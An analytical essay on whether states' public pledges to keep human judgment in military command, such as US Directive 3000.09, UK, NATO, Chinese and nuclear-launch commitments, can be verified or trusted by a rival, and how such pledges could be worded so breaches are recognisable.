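# Credibility of unilateral commitments to keep human judgment in military command

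## Why a rival cannot see whether a human decided

A pledge of human judgment is a state's public promise, outside any treaty, that people, not AI systems, will make certain military decisions. The best-known such policy is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, which sets a standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". Britain's defence ministry uses "appropriate human oversight" and NATO uses "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to a comparison on The Cove, an Australian Army website. Individual commanders make such pledges too. In March 2026, during the US air campaign against Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in a post that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, quote this and the post's next sentence,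 in which Cooper praised AI tools for reducing tasks that took hours or days to seconds.

Suppose state A has pledged to keep human judgment in military command, and state B is its rival. In a crisis, B would probably prefer that officers, not software, make A's decisions, because officers can hesitate or notice that a radar return makes no sense. But A may be a restrained state, which keeps its pledge, or a delegating state, which secretly lets an AI system make decisions it promised to leave to people. Both would publish the same pledge, so B can learn very little from the wording alone. The pledge is credible only to the degree that B has some other reason to believe that A is keeping it and will continue to.

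### From sensor data to an order

Suppose A is fighting a small war against a third country while B watches, and A's air force wants to bomb an ammunition depot. The US military plans most such strikes through the joint air tasking cycle, a 72-hour routine that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe stage by stage. A could use the same routine.

In the first twelve hours, the staff turn the senior commander's guidance into priorities. Over the next day they study possible targets, nominate some and rank them in a list. They place the depot on the list based on satellite images and intelligence reports. Planners work out which weapon would destroy the depot, which aircraft can carry that weapon past the air defences, and which crew, escorts and tankers should go. Often the best match is not available and they have to try again. Once a commander has approved the plan, the staff write the air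 tasking order, which tells every unit what to fly during a given 24 hours. They finish it about twelve hours before that period begins. Afterwards analysts judge the damage, and the staff use their findings to prepare the next list. One cycle routinely handles hundreds of targets.

AI can be used at every point. The last column of the table assumes that B has good satellites and listening posts but no spy in A's headquarters.

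| Stage | Where AI can enter | What B can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Flags objects in images, merges reports into one picture | Satellites and drones passing over |
| Nomination of the target | Picks out candidates and ranks them | Nothing |
| Proposed plan | Matches weapons, aircraft and crews, much as delivery firms schedule vans | At most, aircraft and munitions on the move |
| Approval | Summarises the case for the commander; in the extreme, leaves only a button to press | Nothing |
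| Order | Drafts the order and sends it to the units | Volume and timing of encrypted traffic |
| Strike and assessment | Steers the weapon or chooses its target, estimates the damage | Aircraft, explosions, craters |

A's pledge concerns the approval of strikes, which B cannot see, and the stages B can see help little. In a hypothetical example, A strikes 240 targets a day. If A is restrained, it keeps ten approving officers on each twelve-hour shift, so each officer has twelve targets and an hour for each. If A is delegating, one officer per shift accepts 120 recommendations at half a minute apiece and finishes in an hour. B counts 240 craters in either case. The count is equally probable in both cases, so if B thought them equally likely before counting, it should still think so afterward.

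The pace of a real campaign also doesn't show a rival whether humans decided on each strike. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the strikes on Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). That averages one target every 86 seconds, which is reason for suspicion but little more. Enough officers working in parallel could have given each target several minutes, and planners may have decided on many of the targets long before.

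B also could not tell from the size of A's staff whether a human had decided. In 2022, 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven Smart System, the US military's AI targeting software, to do work that had taken 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003. If B learned of a similar cut in A's headquarters, it could conclude that software now did most of the sorting and matching, but not that the remaining staff had stopped thinking about what they approve.

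### Tactical, operational and strategic command

Tactical decisions concern a single engagement, such as whether an air-defence officer should fire at a missile on the screen. Operational decisions, including those made in the air tasking cycle, arrange many engagements into a campaign. Strategic decisions settle what a war is for, whether to widen it and when to stop.

Commanders want AI "especially at the operational level" because they must combine a lot of information quickly there, according to *AI for Military Decision Making*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental system for this level that generates alternative courses of action for a commander and staff. Strategic uses are less certain. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in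 Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) described AI support for setting a campaign's overall goals as more an aspiration than a fact, though it added that AI-assisted wargames may shape those goals indirectly. That judgement, from June 2025, may already be out of date. An article in Military Strategy Magazine mentions speculation that commanders will end up carrying out valid machine-made strategies that they cannot understand.

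Timing gives B a clue only at the lowest level of command. If A's battery fires within a fraction of a second after a missile appears on radar, no person approved that particular shot. But if a campaign plan took 24 or 72 hours, B cannot tell whether a person or a program made the choice, because either could have done so in that time. Strategic decisions are so rare that B has hardly any pattern to study. B is therefore least able to check a pledge about the higher levels of command, where a mistake would do the most harm.

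### Weapons that act and software that advises

Public argument about military AI has mostly been about autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A decision-support system proposes targets, plans or courses of action for a person to approve. Blanchard and Bruun write that autonomous weapons operate only during the execution of a mission, while decision support can be used throughout the targeting process, from setting the first goals to assessing damage. They add that an autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to harm only if a person believes it and acts on it.

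A system has a human in the loop if a person must approve each action before it happens, and a human on the loop if it acts by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, also cites a category of weapons out of the loop, which choose targets and deliver force with no human input. Even people who know US policy well describe it in contradictory ways. The Pentagon stated in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop", but Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, denies that the policy requires one.

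The same weapon can often operate with or without a human deciding each engagement. The US Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages the selected target independently. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a newer case, the Altius drone from the US company Anduril. The drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to make the final decision on each target. A photograph of the drone or of a Patriot launcher would not show whether a human was making that decision.

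Weapons may be the wrong place to look in any case. In *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the lethal decision is moving from the drone to the software that combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and directs many drones at once. Directive 3000.09 covers weapons but not systems that only make recommendations, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*. B could therefore find that a person fires every weapon in A's forces and still not know whether a person or software chose the targets.

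### Delegation by order and delegation by habit

A state can come to delegate military decisions to an AI system by two routes. The formal route is a rule that gives the system authority to settle them. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine that it has not published. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) summarises what Bloomberg learned about it from internal documents. Under the earlier procedure, a human operator started each action. The new text describes systems in which AI starts some of the steps under human supervision, which moves the human from "in the loop" towards "on the loop" for those steps. A defence official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select or strike targets autonomously. That statement is compatible with the revised doctrine, and a rival without access to the document cannot find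 out how far the change goes.

The other route, nominal approval, requires no order. A person signs off on a machine's recommendation without the time or information to judge it. In its restrained form, A has ten officers on a shift, with an hour for each target. If the war gets worse and A's strikes rise from 240 to 2,400 a day with no added officers, each officer has six minutes per target. No rule has changed, and A's government can still say in good faith that a person approved every strike.

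Six minutes may be enough to assess a depot that analysts have watched for months, but far too little for a house in a crowded street. Blanchard and Bruun accept that good software can give an officer more room to think by taking over the reading of raw intelligence. They also warn that automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own reasoning, can make the officer a "passive approver". *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian research institute CIGI, warns that judgment risks turning into procedure when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them. Witnesses similarly told the US Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to guarantee human control, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

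### Whether A can keep its pledge and whether B can know

Whether A keeps its pledge is a separate question from whether B believes it. A may break the pledge without noticing if human approval becomes nominal, and B may still disbelieve A even if A keeps the pledge perfectly.

Some officials have doubted that a strict pledge could be kept as AI spreads. Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said at a symposium that he no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision (The Washington Times, 2024). A state may also be unable to check its own systems. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, notes that private companies own many of the Pentagon's AI systems and questions whether the Pentagon has the data to monitor how well these systems perform.

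B's ignorance has two sources, which need different remedies. The first is hidden information, meaning that A knows far more about its present practice than B does. The Brennan Center finds that even basic facts about which systems the Pentagon is adopting, and whether their use respects the laws of war, often stay hidden from Congress and the public. A foreign rival has even less access to this information.

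A software setting that determines whether a machine waits for a person has no size, heat or radiation of its own for a rival to measure. By contrast, a missile silo is a large hole in the ground with a concrete lid, and satellites can count silos. Where counting was not enough, nuclear arms control used other physical measurements. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, a 1987 US–Soviet agreement, told one type of missile from another by its neutron emissions. Experts on both sides could check such a reading against an objective standard, and the paper finds no equivalent for AI systems. According to *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), attempts to detect misuse of AI across borders have concentrated on hardware because software spreads easily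 and evades monitoring.

An inspector could count every chip in A's headquarters without learning whether the officers read what they approve. Hardware inspections may help verify who builds which AI systems. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) concludes that, with enough preparation, verifying AI development that relies on thousands of specialised chips could be about as manageable as verification was for nuclear weapons.

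B's other reason for doubt is that A cannot bind its future self. Even if B could place an observer beside every approving officer and become certain that A is restrained today, A could change its mind next year, or in the third week of a war it was losing. An expert quoted in Small Wars Journal (2026) says the US executive branch can have Pentagon directives "reinterpreted, waived or quietly revised" without asking Congress. Revision can also be open. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year after that.

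A state that has demolished a missile silo needs a long time to dig another, and its rival can watch the digging. But switching a Patriot battery from manual to auto-fire takes only an order and a moment at the console, so the rival would get no warning.

A treaty would not remove the problem, since no outside authority can force a state to honour one, as *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) observes. Unwritten restraint can evidently last, and the same report lists weapons on which states have shown it without any formal agreement, including neutron bombs and anti-satellite weapons that scatter debris. But when a state destroys a satellite, its rivals can track the wreckage in orbit, and they would have no comparable evidence if a state broke a pledge to keep human judgment in command.

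## What the US directive requires and what it leaves out

A rival that cannot watch US officers at work can still read the published US policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012, and Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, approved the current one in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the rewrite, called it "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role*. The White House ordered a revision in June 2026, but it had not appeared publicly by early December, so a rival still has to rely on the 2023 version.

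### Which weapons the directive covers

The directive's definitions depend on what the operator does, regardless of how sophisticated the machine is. An autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further intervention by an operator. Some of these are "operator-supervised", the directive's term for weapons with a person on the loop. A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected, such as a missile that homes in on the ship a pilot chose.

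Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new version of the directive dropped the word "human" before "operator" from its definition of an autonomous weapon. The glossary defines an operator as a person, so the definition still refers to a human operator.

An operator may also select a "specific target group" instead of a single target. A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but all tanks of a certain model do not. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive. If the drones then search for the tanks one at a time, the definition doesn't settle whether they are still attacking the group that the commander selected.

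The directive's classification also depends on the word "intended." A drone that can attack alone, like the Altius, still counts as semi-autonomous if the military does not intend it to act autonomously in any mode. A rival could not determine that intention from a captured drone's software.

The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, unarmed platforms, unguided or manually guided munitions, mines, or unexploded ordnance. It also does not apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous "systems that are not weapon systems", which is the most important exclusion for a pledge about military command.

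### Duties on designers and duties on commanders

The best-known sentence in the directive requires designers to leave commanders and operators able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Suppose state A adopts the same rule and builds a launch console that displays each target for as long as the operator likes and waits for confirmation. The console meets the design standard even if A's operators confirm every target within a second.

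A separate clause requires the people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to act with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. The military services must also certify that operators have been trained to exercise appropriate judgment. The directive comes closest to ordering people to use their judgment where it repeats the department's AI Ethical Principles, under which personnel "will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care" in developing and using AI.

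The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains judgment here as broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control of it. On that reading, a commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a stretch of sea to attack enemy warships may have exercised judgment even though no person chose the ship it sank.

The directive requires engineers to test hardware and software in realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts, and to test again after changes. A weapon must complete its engagement within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. The interface must make clear which actions are the operator's and which are the system's, report the system's status, and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive also calls for data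 sources that the relevant personnel can audit and explain.

These requirements help an operator who is trying to judge, since someone who can't tell what a machine is doing has little basis for overruling it. But the directive sets no minimum time for looking at a target and no limit on how many targets one person may approve in an hour.

### Two reviews, four exempt classes and a waiver

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon outside the exempt classes before formal development and again before fielding (making it available for operational use).

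| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for research and engineering, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design gives commanders and operators what they need to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that the interface, doctrine and training allow it |
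| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Safety | The design minimises failures and accounts for risks to non-targets | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring for changes in use, data or surroundings |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

An approved weapon needs new approvals if its algorithms, missions, targets, operating environment or expected countermeasures change substantially. These requirements are demanding on paper, and some department leaders saw them as a de facto barrier to building autonomous weapons at all, according to Lawfare.

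Four classes of weapon skip the senior reviews:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks by firing at equipment, not people. An air-defence battery in automatic mode would seem to belong here.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by firing at equipment.
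- Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

The exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles was new in 2023. Kallenborn, an analyst, told Breaking Defense that it had made a lethal robot dog easier to develop. Exempt weapons still have to meet the directive's testing rules and its requirement on human judgment, but no panel of senior officials has to confirm that they do.

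In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials who conduct the reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. The waiver clause does not cover the sentence on human judgment, but this may make little difference in practice, because without the reviews the senior officials no longer have to check whether a new autonomous weapon satisfies that sentence. The Pentagon must now notify Congress of a waiver but has no duty to notify a rival, and urgent military need is most likely to arise during a crisis, when the rival wants to know whether people are still making the decisions.

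### The dispute over "appropriate"

The directive bans no class of weapon. Horowitz said this to reporters when the department released the 2023 text, and the Congressional Research Service repeats it to correct news reports. The directive also does not require a human "in the loop." CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the 2012 version, pointed out that the phrase had never appeared in Pentagon policy, and it is not in the 2023 directive.

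The glossary also does not define "appropriate", although it defines "operator" and "operating state". The omission is deliberate. In a 2016 statement, the US mission to the United Nations said that the right level of human judgment varies with the environment in which a weapon operates. In an August 2018 white paper, the US government argued that there is no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" because the right level can differ across weapons, types of warfare and even the functions within one weapon.

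The directive sets no specific level of human judgment. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, while the staff planning a strike on an ammunition depot may have days. Requiring ten minutes per target would leave the ship defenceless, and requiring two seconds would be worthless for the depot. This is a good reason not to set a single level for every case, but it does not explain why the department could not publish several, one for each kind of case.

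Critics object that the standard is too vague to apply. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) observes that the standard has lacked a clear definition, and Just Security finds no formal or agreed definition anywhere. A rival therefore can't identify a breach. In the earlier example, A's strikes rose tenfold, which left each officer six minutes per target. A could call six minutes, or even thirty seconds, appropriate to an intense war, and nothing in a text like the US directive would prove it wrong.

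This objection applies only to the directive's standard. A military service would clearly breach the directive if it fielded an autonomous weapon designed to attack people with neither the required approvals nor a waiver, and an auditor with access to the files could prove it by checking for the signatures. A rival can't see those files, and it cares more about whether anyone exercised judgment when the weapon was used than about the paperwork.

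The US Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make the standard more specific in a draft defence bill that it finished in June 2026. The draft would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", which puts the duty on people as well as on designers. According to the Arms Control Association, it would also require weapons to have means of intervention and termination, a fail-safe for manual control, adequate monitoring data for the people in charge, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. Those records would let an investigator reconstruct what the machine had recommended and why. But, as NOTUS reported, the draft doesn't spell out what human judgment would look like, so the investigator would still have no standard for deciding whether personnel had exercised enough of it.

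### Software that proposes targets or plans campaigns

The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, which leaves out advisory software, at least on the plainest reading. The directive lists identifying potential targets, cueing them to an operator and prioritizing selected targets among the functions that a semi-autonomous weapon may perform. Its testing and interface rules apply to software that performs these functions inside a missile system, but not to the same code when it runs on a server at headquarters and sends its results to a staff officer.

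Just Security, by contrast, considers it unclear whether the directive would cover AI agents that propose courses of action to commanders. There is some room for doubt because the directive doesn't define "weapon system" and refers readers to the department's dictionary of military terms. A lawyer could argue that software wired directly to a group of armed drones is part of one weapon system with them. The argument is much weaker for a program that drafts a campaign plan and sends it to a general as a document.

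Some rules still apply to planning software. Horowitz said in 2023 that any system using AI, weapon or not, has to follow the department's AI principles, including the one about appropriate judgment and care. The department has been implementing those principles through six "Responsible AI" tenets that it set out in a 2021 memo. In NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz, who directed a review of the tenets for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, stressed that the memo is "not a department instruction".

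GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published in October 2026, reports on a survey of officials from ten military AI projects, some at an early stage. Most had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets, but four said their project's requirements were not aligned with them, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The division managing education on the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts. By then the department was reporting 378 uses of AI. Ten projects are a small sample, but they suggest that the rules for planning software are looser than those for a missile, and that compliance is patchy.

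Bondar and Mande's 2026 paper for CSIS proposes to close the gap by changing the definition. The directive's test is whether a person intervenes between activation and attack, regardless of what the weapon is made of, so software that directs drones could qualify as readily as a drone. They would therefore define an autonomous weapon system as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, "whether embodied in a munition or running as the software" that commands one. They want the United States to build such software faster and to extend the directive's system of assurance and accountability to it.

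The proposal makes sense for software that directs drones, though it would do less for command decisions. Bondar and Mande write that their definition would cover any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill, and a program that drafts a campaign plan could lead to one. But the definition still requires the agent to select and engage targets without further human intervention. A planning program that waits for a general's signature does not meet this condition, however quickly the general signs. A state that wanted its pledge to cover nominal approval would need a rule about the approval itself, because a broader definition of a weapon would not cover it.

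### The claim that a human is always in the loop

In June 2026 a Defense Department official described US policy to NOTUS in much broader terms. The official claimed that an operator had always been in the loop under the directive, and said the military ensures that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions".

The US directive covers only weapons, so it has no rule about operational decisions in general. It also does not require a person to approve every engagement. If it did, there would be no point in defining a class of weapon that attacks without further operator input and setting out how officials can approve such a weapon, as the directive does. It also exempts some weapons from senior review on the understanding that an operator will only supervise them.

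The official may have been describing practice. Just Security knows of no reports that the United States has deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, though it notes that the Pentagon has never directly denied doing so. Even so, "always" is hard to reconcile with defensive systems that can fire automatically under supervision. The Pentagon could also end a practice that the directive doesn't require without changing the directive.

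Suppose A has adopted the American text and its spokesman makes the same statement. B now has two versions of the pledge. If B relies on the spokesman, it will conclude that A has broken its word the first time one of A's air-defence batteries fires in automatic mode, even though A's officers followed their rules. If B relies on the text, it will conclude that the spokesman was careless or trying to mislead, and it will discount the next reassurance, which might be accurate. B would do better to rely on the text, because A's officers have to follow it.

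The mismatch is weak evidence that A is secretly delegating, because officials in restrained states also confuse these terms, and the US department's own leaders disagreed about what the directive's review was for. Some of B's analysts would probably treat it as evidence anyway. The greater harm is to A if it is in fact restrained, because its most reassuring sentence makes a claim that B can refute by reading a public document.

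### A plan signed in two minutes

Assume again that A has adopted the directive word for word. An AI system used by the general staff drafts the next day's operational plan. The plan lists 240 targets and assigns each a weapon, an aircraft and a time. The general reads it for two minutes, or half a second per target, and signs.

The AI system is not a weapon, so the directive does not apply to it. No senior official had to approve it, and its developers did not have to follow the directive's rules on testing and interfaces.

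The plan does, however, call for guided missiles, which are semi-autonomous weapons, so the directive applies to them. The missiles are exempt from the senior reviews, but they had to pass their tests and be designed to allow for human judgment. Signing the plan hastily doesn't change how the missiles were designed, so it doesn't breach that requirement.

The general's own conduct is harder to judge. The directive requires appropriate care in authorising the use of covered weapons, which the general did by signing. Two minutes could be enough if the general's staff had spent three days examining the targets and left the general to decide only whether the whole plan served its purpose, even though half a second per target sounds like a clear failure. If the staff had examined nothing either, most people would say that nobody took appropriate care, but an investigator still couldn't point to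 a step that the directive required and the general skipped. The law of war would probably give the investigator a firmer basis, and it binds the general with or without the directive.

The missiles count as semi-autonomous only if an operator selected their targets, but the officer loaded 240 sets of coordinates that the AI system had chosen. The glossary defines target selection as identifying a target for engagement, which the software did. On a strict reading, the software and the missiles together acted as an autonomous weapon, and A needed two sets of senior approvals that it never sought. On a lenient reading, it is enough that the officer could have refused any of the targets. A's defence ministry would surely choose the lenient reading, because the strict one would classify a great deal of ordinary AI-assisted targeting as the use of autonomous weapons.

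The directive applies to the plan only because it fires missiles, and B could not establish a breach even with a recording of the general signing. If the plan instead moved two armoured divisions up to B's border and fired nothing, B might find this the most alarming decision of the war, but the directive would not apply, even if the general had signed the plan without reading it.

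## Wording a pledge so that a breach can be recognised

The general who signed a 240-target plan after two minutes broke no clear rule, because no rule set out what a signature had to involve. A government that wants its pledge to be testable has to close that gap in the text, by answering six questions:

1. Which decisions does the pledge cover? "The use of force" leaves out an order that moves two armoured divisions to B's border.
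2. Who must decide? "A human" could be a corporal at a console or the head of government.
3. What counts as deciding? If the text doesn't say, a click counts.
4. What exceptions apply? Most armed forces will want one for shooting down incoming missiles. An exception for urgent military need could cover most of a war.
5. How long does the pledge last, and does it hold in wartime?
6. What event would show a breach? It should be something that either happened or didn't, such as the release of a weapon with no officer's name in the log.

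If a drafter can't name such an event, one of the other answers is usually too vague. At this stage, the event only has to be one that an honest auditor inside A's headquarters could find, even if B couldn't see it. Without such an event, an outside inspector would have nothing to look for.

### How four existing pledges answer

The UK Ministry of Defence set out its policy in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024). NATO adopted its principles for AI in 2021 and revised them in 2024. The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in 2023, and 47 states had endorsed it by that November (Vergun, *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*). China set out its view of autonomous weapons in a working paper for UN talks in July 2022.

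| | UK (JSP 936) | NATO principles | Political Declaration | China's 2022 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Nearly all defence uses of AI, including planning software | Military uses of AI in general | Military uses of AI, including software that makes recommendations | Use of autonomous weapons |
| Who decides | People whom each project must identify | Humans, unspecified | "Relevant personnel", with senior officials overseeing high-consequence uses | Humans, unspecified |
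| What counts as deciding | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care" | "Appropriate care" and informed judgment | Being able to suspend the weapon |
| Exceptions | Projects that can't comply may adapt the rules after assessing the risk | None | None | None |
| Duration | Review at least every two years | No term | No term | No term |
| Event that shows a breach | Missing paperwork, or a failure to halt a dangerous system | None | Hardly any | A weapon with all five of the features China calls unacceptable |

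JSP 936 is the most detailed of the four, and it covers software that the US directive on autonomous weapons leaves out, such as tools that develop courses of action, allocate tasks and plan logistics. It also creates duties that an auditor could check. Each major part of the ministry must send a senior official an annual statement of ethical assurance, backed by evidence. If a system in operation behaves outside acceptable bounds, the ministry must stop using it until it has reviewed the problem.

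JSP 936 is much harder to test on human judgment itself. The ministry declines to list which systems comply because, it says, compliance depends on how a system does something, not what it does. That is sensible engineering advice, but it leaves a rival with no forbidden act to look for. The cover note also describes the document as in many ways "the aiming point or ideal end state", so a gap between the rules and practice wouldn't prove bad faith. The current version dates from November 2024, with a review due by November 2026.

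If A's general had served under the British rules, those rules would have covered the planning software, and the project would have had to document where people were involved and who was accountable. But if the document said only that the general approves each plan, a general who signed after two minutes would still comply with it.

The Political Declaration comes closer to addressing nominal approval. It calls for states to train the people who use or approve AI systems to understand the systems' limits and reduce automation bias. Most of its measures, though, start with "States should". Endorsing states do say they "will" release "appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures, but a state that released nothing could reply that nothing was appropriate. NATO's standard has the same weakness. The Cove quotes the clause that accompanies it, "clear human responsibility shall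 apply". An investigator could use that clause to identify whom to blame, but not to establish what that person should have done.

China's paper is easier to test but forbids very little. It calls autonomous weapons unacceptable if they are lethal, run without any human intervention throughout their task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features, as the wording suggests, an off switch is enough to make it acceptable. A state gives up almost nothing by renouncing weapons with all five, because few generals would want a weapon that they couldn't stop and that killed their own troops.

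### Nuclear launch

Decisions to launch nuclear weapons are rare and few people have the authority to make them, so a pledge about them can be short and fairly exact. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review, a public statement of nuclear policy, promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. According to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), that review is still the most recent formal one because the Pentagon chose to conduct a less formal "nuclear strategy review" in 2026.

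According to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, the Trump administration repeated an earlier administration's promise in a May 2026 report to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The new wording refers to a human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions and drops the reference to critical actions. That could make the promise broader, since it no longer exempts minor steps, or weaker, since one person somewhere in the chain might now satisfy it.

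"Informing" is the hardest word in the pledge to apply. Suppose early-warning software reports 40 incoming missiles, and a duty officer passes the report to the president without being able to check it. People informed the president and made the decision, yet the software's report may have determined the outcome. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that states must turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. Here, a safeguard might be a rule that the officer confirm the report with a second, independent sensor.

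The most obvious breach would be a launch that no person ordered, but B would discover it too late. A better pledge would define the breach as an earlier event, such as connecting any software that can send a valid launch order without a person's code. A's own auditors could check for that in peacetime.

Britain and France made a similar promise jointly with the United States in a 2022 working paper. SIPRI (2025), the Swedish peace research institute, quotes their commitment to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical" to decisions on nuclear use. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) record a broader public commitment, made by Britain alone, to human control of its nuclear weapons "at all times", however it uses AI in its strategic systems. Neither government appears to have withdrawn these statements.

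In November 2024 President Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. This covers less than the US, British and French wording because it applies only to the decision, not to the steps that inform it or carry it out. Its standing is also less certain, since Biden left office two months later. Experts still treat it as something to build on. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (September 2026), by an American and a Chinese author, proposed further steps, and The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026) traced their idea to the Biden–Xi principle.

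Russia's position is looser. In a comment to the UN in December 2024, it called human control over weapons that use AI "an important constraint", but made no specific promise about nuclear launch. Russia was also the only state to oppose language on AI in nuclear command in earlier drafts at the 2026 NPT conference, according to InDepthNews, and negotiators then dropped the language. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* reported that the conference still ended without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so.

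As of December 2026, the US promise is in a recent official text, and the British and French promises are in older ones. The Biden–Xi principle still stands, but neither government has turned it into detailed rules. Russia has offered only a general sentiment. None of these is a formal renunciation. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) observes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow an algorithm that launches weapons by itself, but have not formally committed to renouncing one.

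They have also resisted pressure from other states to go further. Every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a 2025 UN resolution on AI and nuclear risk, including the three that had already made the promise. At a UN conference on December 4, 2026, the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. Lederer (2026), in *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*, reported that all nine had boycotted the conference.

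### Who signed the collective texts

Collective declarations could give many states a common wording, so that a rival would have to learn only one standard instead of a separate one for each state. The declaration most relevant to command is the outcome document of the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. It states that decision-support systems should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". REAIM (2026) also recommends audit trails, incident reports and clear chains of command, and lists training and fatigue among the factors that should determine how much human involvement is appropriate.

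Only 35 of the 85 states present signed on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45. Britain, France and Pakistan are the only nuclear-armed signatories. The United States, China, Russia, India, Israel and North Korea did not sign.

Earlier texts had wider support. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singapore research institute RSIS, counts more than 50 endorsements for the 2023 text, including those of the United States and China, and more than 60 for the 2024 text, which the United States endorsed and China did not. RSIS also found that the 2026 text left out a call for a binding agreement on human control of nuclear use, which an expert commission had recommended the previous September. The 2024 text had at least mentioned nuclear weapons.

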